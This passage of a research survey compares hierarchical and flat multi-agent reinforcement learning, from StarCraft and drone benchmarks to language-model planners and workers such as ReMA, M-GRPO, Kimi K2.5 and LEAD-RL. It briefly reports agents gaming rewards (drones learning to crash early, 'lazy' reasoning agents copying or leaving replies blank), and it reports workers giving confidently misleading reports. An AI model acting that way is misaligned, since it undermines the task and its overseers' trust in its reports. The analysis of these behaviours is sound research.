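Exploration is probably at least as important for teams. Suppose four firefighters must all go to the correct one of four doors. If each picks a door at random, they succeed on average once in 256 attempts. If an upper level picks one door at random for all of them, they succeed once in four. RODE's small action sets and HMASD's bonuses for recognisable behaviour also seem to have helped mainly with exploration.

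But the argument that a flat policy can be equally good assumes that the robot observes the full state, and members of a team usually don't. An allocator that observes the whole town can send a firefighter to a fire the firefighter can't see, which no flat policy acting on local observations can do reliably. The hierarchical team's advantage then comes from communication, and a flat team whose members can communicate might do as well.

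The single-robot experiments also involve nothing like dividing a team between sub-tasks. The best evidence on team division comes from ALMA, whose learned allocator did at least as well as hand-written rules when both used the same lower-level algorithm.

### Flat methods with careful tuning

RODE's paper reported clear gains over QMIX on the hardest StarCraft maps. Yu and colleagues put RODE's published scores next to their own results for MAPPO and for QMIX, which they had tuned with a search of the same size. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *RIIT*, tuned QMIX too, and an appendix describes a separate search for each map to show it at its best. These are the median win rates on the five hardest maps:

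| Map | RODE | MAPPO, same experience as RODE | MAPPO, up to 10 million steps | QMIX, tuned by Yu and colleagues | QMIX, tuned by Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (6 against 24) | 66% | 94% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 97% | 94% | 94% | 39% | 100% |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 78% | 78% | 88% | 9% | 84% |
| 8 Stalkers and Zealots against 9 | 97% | 75% | 84% | 83% | 75% |
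| Mixed infantry team (MMM2) | 90% | 52% | 91% | 88% | 100% |

With equal experience, RODE was well ahead of MAPPO on two maps and well behind on one. With more experience, MAPPO caught up on the mixed infantry map and pulled ahead on the Hydralisk map, but still trailed by more than ten points on the Stalker and Zealot map. RODE's lead over MAPPO therefore comes partly from learning faster.

QMIX beat RODE on four of the five maps when tuned by Hu and colleagues, but only on the corridor map when tuned by Yu and colleagues. Both versions of QMIX trained for up to 10 million steps, whereas RODE usually trained for two million. Hu and colleagues also used a newer version of StarCraft and warn against comparing their scores directly with earlier ones.

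In experiments by Hu and colleagues, QMIX with its original settings won 0% of battles on both the corridor and Hydralisk maps. They changed the optimiser, used learning targets computed over several steps and kept a smaller store of recent episodes. On the Hydralisk map, they also reduced the share of random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000, which alone raised the win rate by 38 points. None of these changes adds a level of hierarchy. The longer period of random actions simply improves exploration, which is consistent with the single-robot experiments.

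Hu and colleagues then gave the same tuning search to several methods whose papers had claimed to improve on QMIX, and QMIX beat them all. One of these methods, LICA, had used a critic with about 30 million parameters and 64 million steps of experience, and it did badly with 389,000 parameters and less experience. The result shows that a published lead can disappear once the baseline is tuned equally, but these methods are all flat, so it does not show that role-based methods would lose their lead too.

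MAPPO is also easy to underrate. In single-agent training, researchers commonly split each batch of experience into 32 or 64 parts and reuse it tens of times. Yu and colleagues found that splitting the batch into four parts made MAPPO fail on every map in that test, and that not splitting it was best on 22 of 23 maps. A hierarchy could therefore look better than it is when compared with MAPPO run on the usual single-agent settings.

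The apparent gain also depends on which flat method is used for comparison. In a hard counterattack exercise in simulated football, MAPPO scored in 77% of attempts and tuned QMIX in 3%. A hierarchical method that scored in 40% would far outperform QMIX but still do much worse than MAPPO.

### Random battles in SMACv2

A memorised script can win battles on many of the original StarCraft maps, so an allocator that learns to send units 1 to 3 north at step 20 may only appear to be coordinating. SMACv2, by Ellis and colleagues, prevents this by randomising units and starting positions. It also gives each type of unit its true sight and attack range, whereas the original used the same values for all units.

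A learned allocator should be more useful on SMACv2, because the best way to divide the team changes from battle to battle. The results so far do not show this. Flat IPPO and MAPPO beat HiMPPO on SMACv2, and the gains reported for RODE, LDSA and HMASD are on the original SMAC maps.

### A hierarchy of critics

A hierarchy can also exist only during training. In *Hierarchical Lead Critic based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eckel and Meeß, 2026), each agent has an ordinary flat policy and acts on its own observations, with no goals or allocator. The hierarchy is in the critics, with a local critic that evaluates one agent by its own reward and a "lead critic" that evaluates a group of agents by a shared reward. Each agent's policy learns first from the local critic and then from the lead critic. The agent draws a new action between the two updates, so the lead critic evaluates the policy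 as updated by the local critic.

Eckel and Meeß tested the method, HLC, with simulated drones that escort a moving target in formation or spread out evenly around it. The baselines were HASAC, with one critic for the whole team, and ISAC, with only local critics. Over five training runs each, HLC learned faster and reached higher returns than both. In an older navigation game, it did about as well as HASAC.

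One test with eight drones shows how the two kinds of reward complement each other. The episode ends when any drone crashes, and the drone that crashed receives −320. A drone that flies badly but safely for all 200 steps can receive a total reward as low as −200. If one drone crashes at once, the team's total is about −320, which amounts to only −40 per drone for a critic that uses just the team's reward. HASAC soon learned to crash early, but HLC did not, because its local critics assign the whole penalty to the drone that crashed.

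Eckel and Meeß ran several controls. HLC's policy network is more elaborate than the two baselines', but HLC still beat both when it used their simple network. Giving the baselines more training updates per step of experience did not help them. When HLC averaged the two critics' updates instead of applying them in turn, it learned more slowly and did worse at surrounding the target, but it still beat the baselines.

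The averaged version suggests that much of the gain comes from learning from two rewards. HASAC learned only from the team's reward and ISAC only from individual ones, so neither had the same information as HLC. A flat policy with one critic, trained on a weighted sum of both rewards, would have been another useful baseline. Eckel and Meeß also designed one of the drone tasks and heavily modified the other. HLC only tied on the one unmodified benchmark.

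### A conductor for the team

Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HCPO*, add an upper level that picks one of ten instructions for the whole team at every step. This "conductor" reads the full state during training. The instructions have no fixed meaning, and each agent chooses its action given the instruction M:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}\mid s) = \sum_{M} w(M\mid s)\,\prod_i \pi^i(a^i\mid s, M)$$

Here w(M|s) is the probability that the conductor picks M, and π^i is agent i's policy. The sum lets agents coordinate their random choices. If two firefighters each independently choose east or west with equal probability, they split up half the time. If instruction 1 means east and instruction 2 means west, the conductor can pick either at random and the firefighters always stay together. During training, each agent also learns to imitate the conductor from its own observations, so the team needs no communication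 afterwards.

On five of the original StarCraft maps, with five runs per map, HCPO won 97.8% of battles on average. A2PO, the best flat baseline, won 95.0%, and two other flat methods, HAPPO and HATRPO, each won about 89%. On two of the maps, a flat baseline matched HCPO. On a simulated running robot whose joints are split between two agents, HCPO's final return was about 23% higher than the next best method's.

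The most useful control keeps the agents' training method and changes only the conductor. HCPO learned faster and won more battles with a conductor than without one, and a conductor that gave random instructions did worse than the learned one. The benefit therefore comes from the upper level. It does not require extra information after training, since the agents' local copies of the conductor did about as well as the central original. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit largely to exploration, and HCPO's agents visited a wider range of states early in training than agents trained with two flat methods.

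The size of the lead over flat methods is less certain, because the comparison did not include MAPPO or QMIX. Yu and colleagues report MAPPO scores that average 96.0% on the same five maps, less than two points below HCPO. Because the scores come from separate experiments, a gap that small is weak evidence that HCPO is better. Liu and colleagues also ran the baselines largely with the baselines' published settings. MAVEN, a hierarchical method related to QMIX, won only 24%, whereas QMIX averages 87% on these maps in the results of Yu and colleagues.

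### In defence of two levels

Removing sub-task information from a hierarchical method to make a comparison equal can be artificial, because a fire service knows where the fires are and a warehouse has a list of orders. Designers will use such information, and a hierarchy gives them an obvious place to put it. Giving a flat policy the same information may not help much, because the policy then has to learn which parts matter to which agent. ALMA's agents, for example, did much worse without their masks.

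Better exploration is also a real benefit. The experiments with one robot show that simpler methods can provide it too, but someone has to design and tune those methods. Two methods with equal scores on one task are not equally useful if one learns skills that can be reused in the next task, as the common skills in HiSSD were. Proofs for a single agent also show that known or discovered blocks of states can greatly reduce the experience needed.

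Some ablations in this field are strong. The tests of ALMA and HCPO changed the upper level but kept the lower-level training method, so differences in the lower-level algorithm cannot explain the gains. The comparisons with flat methods are weaker evidence.

### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would give the flat team everything the two-level team has. In the firefighting game, that means the list of fires, the separate reward for each building and, if the allocator still runs after training, a message from a central network every five steps. ALMA beat COPA, a baseline that has such messages, but a complete comparison would need a flat method that has the messages, the list and the rewards.

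All methods would get the same tuning budget, for example 40 settings each on two tuning tasks, and would then be evaluated in new runs on different tasks. Hu and colleagues similarly used two maps to find one general setting for each method. The number of skills and the length of each assignment count as settings. Recorded data and earlier training of the lower level count as experience.

The test would then compare the full method with four reduced versions:

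| Version that does as well as the full method | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| Flat team with the same information and rewards | Information |
| The same flat team, learning partly from the two-level team's experience | Exploration |
| Two levels with a random allocator | The lower level, or simply keeping a goal for several steps |
| Two levels with a hand-written allocator | Dividing the task, without a need to learn the allocation |

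If none of these versions performs as well, the learned allocation is probably responsible for the gains. The second version applies the shadow agent of Nachum and colleagues to a team. QMIX suits it well because it learns from stored experience, while MAPPO discards old data. In the two versions with another allocator, the lower level should train from scratch with that allocator, as in ALMA's tests, because policies trained for one allocator may perform badly under another.

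Small leads on the hardest maps are also weak evidence when they come from only a few training runs. On the Stalker and Zealot map, MAPPO's win rate had a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. The average of six runs therefore has a standard error of about 15 points, and reducing that to 5 points would take more than 50 runs.

The tasks should range from separable to inseparable. The designer could move the two fires closer together, let sparks fly between them, or make both crews use the same hydrant. If the benefit comes from splitting the task, it should shrink as the sub-tasks become harder to separate. One version should have a single fire that needs all four firefighters. If the two-level team keeps its full lead on that version, the lead cannot come from dividing the work.

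## Are teams of language-model agents trained in the same way?

A language model can lead a team of other language models. For example, to find which European capital has the oldest fire station still in use, a planner might write one instruction per capital, give each to a separate copy of the model and combine the copies' reports into an answer. The planner is the allocator, the copies are workers (often called sub-agents), and the instructions are the goals. Many such systems rely only on a prompt to divide the work, while others use reinforcement learning to train the planner, the workers or both.

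Most of these use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. GRPO is a policy-gradient algorithm without a critic. The model attempts the same question several times, and the advantage of attempt j depends on how its reward compares with the others:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}$$

If one attempt in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In a team, one attempt contains text from the planner and perhaps a dozen workers, so training rewards or penalizes all of them with a single number.

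### A planner and a solver

*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of a model to solve maths problems. A "meta-thinking" agent writes a plan, and a "reasoning" agent writes the solution. Because there is only one worker, the planner doesn't have to choose who gets the sub-task, and the plan is the sub-task. Both agents earn a reward when the final answer is correct, with small adjustments for factors such as correct formatting. One agent trains while the other stays fixed, and then they swap.

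With a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMA averaged 53.1% on seven maths tests, against 50.5% for a single agent trained with reinforcement learning. The average weights every test equally, and the whole lead comes from the two smallest tests, with 30 and 40 questions, where ReMA solved seven more questions. On the other five tests it was half a point behind on average. When the models instead had to judge which of two answers was better, ReMA beat the single agent with one base model and lost to it with another. Every method had one attempt per question, but the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) may have differed.

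In a longer version, the two agents exchange several messages, sharing one network and differing only in their prompts. Training this version raised accuracy by about five points on average across seven tests, but the result depended heavily on the limits for message length and number of turns. With some settings, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote empty messages.

### Lazy agents

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that the reasoning agent in ReMA learns to do very little. It copies or summarises the planner's message, or leaves its reply blank, and the planner solves the problem. The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding one message from the model and checking how much the probabilities for the next message changed. During training, the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's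 grew. On a test of 500 maths problems, the trained pair scored 74.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 75.0%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised the score to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which divides each turn's update by T, the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose two conversations start in the same way and both reach the right answer, one after two turns and the other after six. Each turn of the short one has a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the long one 1/6, so training reinforces the short one's choices three times as strongly. More generally, if Z is the update a turn would get without the division, the short conversation gets the larger update whenever

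$$\frac{\|Z_{\text{long}}\|}{\|Z_{\text{short}}\|} < \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}$$

Early in training, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than others, so the division favoured them.

This explains a preference for short conversations only when they succeed. If both conversations fail, the same formula gives the short one three times the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' claim that short failures are penalised less does not follow from their theorem.

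Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by T and adds two signals to each step's advantage:

$$A^{\text{step}} = \tilde A + \alpha\,\tilde C + \beta\,\tilde R$$

Here Ã is the usual advantage from the final answer, and α and β are weights. C̃ measures how much a message influences the next one, averaged over messages with a similar meaning in other attempts, so that one lucky wording counts for less. A confident mistake also influences the next message, so Ã is still needed to separate good messages from bad ones. R̃ scores restarts, in which the reasoning agent discards its own earlier replies and starts again from the planner's instructions. A restart gets +1 if hiding the old replies makes a correct final answer more probable or a wrong one less probable, and −1 in the opposite cases.

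| Average over seven maths tests | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| ReMA | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Single agent trained with GRPO | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Dr. MAMR | 58.4% | 62.5% |

On four of the tests with the smaller model, restoring the division by T lowered the score by 5 points on average, removing the influence signal lowered it by 6, and removing restarts lowered it by 3.

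The comparison with ReMA may not be like for like. With the smaller model, four of ReMA's seven scores, including the 74.4%, match those in the ReMA paper to two decimal places, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused them. The agents in that paper exchanged only one plan and one solution and trained on different problems. The comparison with the single agent is more informative, though it again gives each system one attempt rather than an equal number of tokens.

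### Training the planner, the workers or both

In web research, a planner can call workers any number of times. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents M-GRPO, which trains a main agent and a sub-agent as two separate models. The main agent writes each sub-task, decides when to delegate it and composes the answer. The sub-agent searches the web, opens pages and returns its findings.

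The main agent gets 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The sub-agent gets 0.1 for format, 0.4 if the main agent's answer is correct, and up to 0.5 from another language model that grades how well the sub-agent carried out its sub-task. This grade works like a feudal reward. If its format is right, a sub-agent gets 0.6 for a perfect search even when the main agent's answer is wrong, and 0.5 when the answer is correct but its search is graded zero.

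The number of worker calls varies between attempts, but training needs batches of a fixed size. M-GRPO therefore uses exactly eight worker runs per attempt, copying random runs if there are too few and dropping random ones if there are too many. If the planner delegated only twice, each run appears about four times. Every attempt then has the same total weight, but a run counts for more just because the planner delegated less.

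Hong and colleagues found that training both agents worked better than training only the main agent, which worked better than training a single agent with the sub-agent's tools. The two-agent system used 64 processors for training and the single agent used 32, so their computing resources were not equal.

The Chinese company Moonshot trains only the planner. In the method that the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, the planner creates workers as needed, and the workers are fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in its training. Because a correct answer does not prove that every worker did well, freezing them avoids having to divide the credit. It also keeps the planner's problem stable, as the fixed controller in HMM does. The planner's reward is

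$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The reward has three terms. The first rewards the planner for creating workers, because planners otherwise tend to do everything themselves. That alone would encourage the planner to create many pointless workers, so the second term rewards sub-tasks that workers complete. The third rewards the quality of the final result. The first two terms shrink to zero during training.

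Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps, which count only the slowest worker in each round:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

If three workers run in parallel for 10, 12 and 40 steps and the planner takes one step, the round takes 41 steps. Splitting the 40-step job into two parallel halves shortens the round to 21 steps, but adding ten quick workers doesn't shorten it. The total time is again the makespan, summed over rounds.

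By May 2026, Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system covered by the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) whose developer had disclosed training the planner with reinforcement learning. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page for the next version, also describes frozen workers, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* advertises up to 300 of them.

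Other researchers also train only the planner. The planner in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) has 4 billion parameters and assigns up to four calls at a time to fixed models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) rewards the planner for performance, low cost and well-formed plans. The method tries several decisions from the same point to show more directly which one made the difference.

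### Credit for each report

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, train planner and workers together as one shared network. The only reward in their method, LEAD-RL, is for a correct final answer. During training, a separate language model that knows the right answer labels each worker's report helpful, neutral or harmful, without seeing whether the team succeeded. The label c then decides how much of the team's advantage A the worker receives:

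$$g(c,A) = \begin{cases} \max(A,0) & \text{helpful} \\ A & \text{neutral} \\ \min(A,0) & \text{harmful} \end{cases}$$

With the GRPO numbers above, a harmful report in the successful attempt gets 0 instead of +1.73, and a helpful report in a failed attempt gets 0 instead of −0.58. The method then divides each worker's credit by the number of workers in that attempt whose credit is not zero. Three such workers would get at most 0.58 each, so an attempt with many workers does not dominate the update.

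Wu and colleagues tested four versions of a 124-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web:

| Training | Correct answers | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples only | 72.5% | 403 |
| Then reinforcement learning, planner only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Then reinforcement learning, both, same credit for all | 71.0% | 323 |
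| Then reinforcement learning, both, credit by report (LEAD-RL) | 73.5% | 244 |

Reinforcement learning made the team worse unless the credit depended on each report. Imitation had already raised the score from 58.0%, and reinforcement learning with report-dependent credit added only one more point. That gain is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.2 points for a score near 73% on BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The reduction in critical steps is much clearer than the gain in accuracy.

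These results also conflict with those of Hong and colleagues, whose shared outcome reward worked. But they based half of each worker's reward on the quality of its own searches, so both studies suggest that workers need some individual credit. *MoRSE* (2026) reports a similar problem with undivided credit. When training compared attempts that had taken different routes through the team, updates became unstable and results levelled off early.

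### Against a single agent

Kimi K2.5 answered 78.4% of the BrowseComp questions as a team and 60.6% as a single agent. Much of that gap arises because a long search fills a single agent's context window, whereas each worker in a team starts with an empty one and returns only a summary. When the single agent could discard old search results, it reached 74.9%, 3.5 points below the team. The team was also 3 to 4.5 times as fast on a benchmark of broad searches, but these comparisons did not equalise the number of tokens.

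Wu and colleagues come closest to an equal budget. They ran each model with and without workers under the same limit:

| Model | Without workers | With workers |
|---|---|---|
| Ling-3-Flash, before LEAD-RL's training | 59.0% | 58.0% |
| Ling-3-Flash, after it | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.2% | 72.3% |

The three larger models gained six to nine points from delegating without this training, and the trained model gained seven. Training therefore seems to have taught a smaller model to benefit from delegating, as larger ones already could. Wu and colleagues list token use only for the runs with workers, so the single agents may have used fewer tokens than the limit allowed. The trained model had also practised as a team, so a version trained to work alone might have done better than 66.5%.

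Running more workers at once does not always produce a faster answer. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most workers running at once, but its speed-up was no larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer.

### What carries over from robots and games

ALMA's allocator chooses from a list of fires or armies, and RODE and HMASD need the number of labels in advance. A language-model planner can instead write any sub-task it can describe and decide how many to create. Matching workers to sub-tasks is usually trivial because the workers are identical copies, so the hard part is dividing the question well. Matching becomes a problem again if the workers differ, as in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, where one specialises in programming.

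Unlike untrained firefighters, language-model workers also start out competent. They can already search the web, for example, so a planner can learn while the workers stay frozen, which avoids non-stationarity between the levels. But a model that can do the sub-tasks may still be unable to delegate them, as Ling-3-Flash was before training.

Workers rarely interfere with one another because reading a web page does not change it. ALMA's condition that each sub-task's transitions depend only on the agents assigned to it therefore holds almost exactly. The condition would fail if several workers edited the same file.

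Assigning credit is as hard here as in StarCraft. ALMA's designers could give each building its own reward, but no simulator can score a paragraph of findings, so M-GRPO and LEAD-RL use another language model as a judge. LEAD-RL's judge needs the correct answer, which limits training to questions with known answers. In the test of the trained system, about 59% of reports were neutral, and for these the worker's credit depends only on whether the team succeeded.

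A planner can still assign sub-tasks that its workers cannot complete. HRAC can restrict a robot's goals to positions a few steps away, but there is no comparable measure of how far a question is from its answer, which may not be on the web. Moonshot's reward for completed sub-tasks discourages impossible instructions, but it also rewards trivial ones. The planner also has to judge whether a sub-task succeeded. This is harder than checking whether a robot reached the right door, because a false report can look just like a true one. About one in ten reports from LEAD-RL's trained workers was confidently misleading.

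When sub-tasks overlap, language-model agents waste work rather than collide. If two workers both look up Vienna's fire stations, the second search adds nothing. LEAD-RL's judge labels duplicated work as neutral, so if the team's answer is right, training reinforces both searches.
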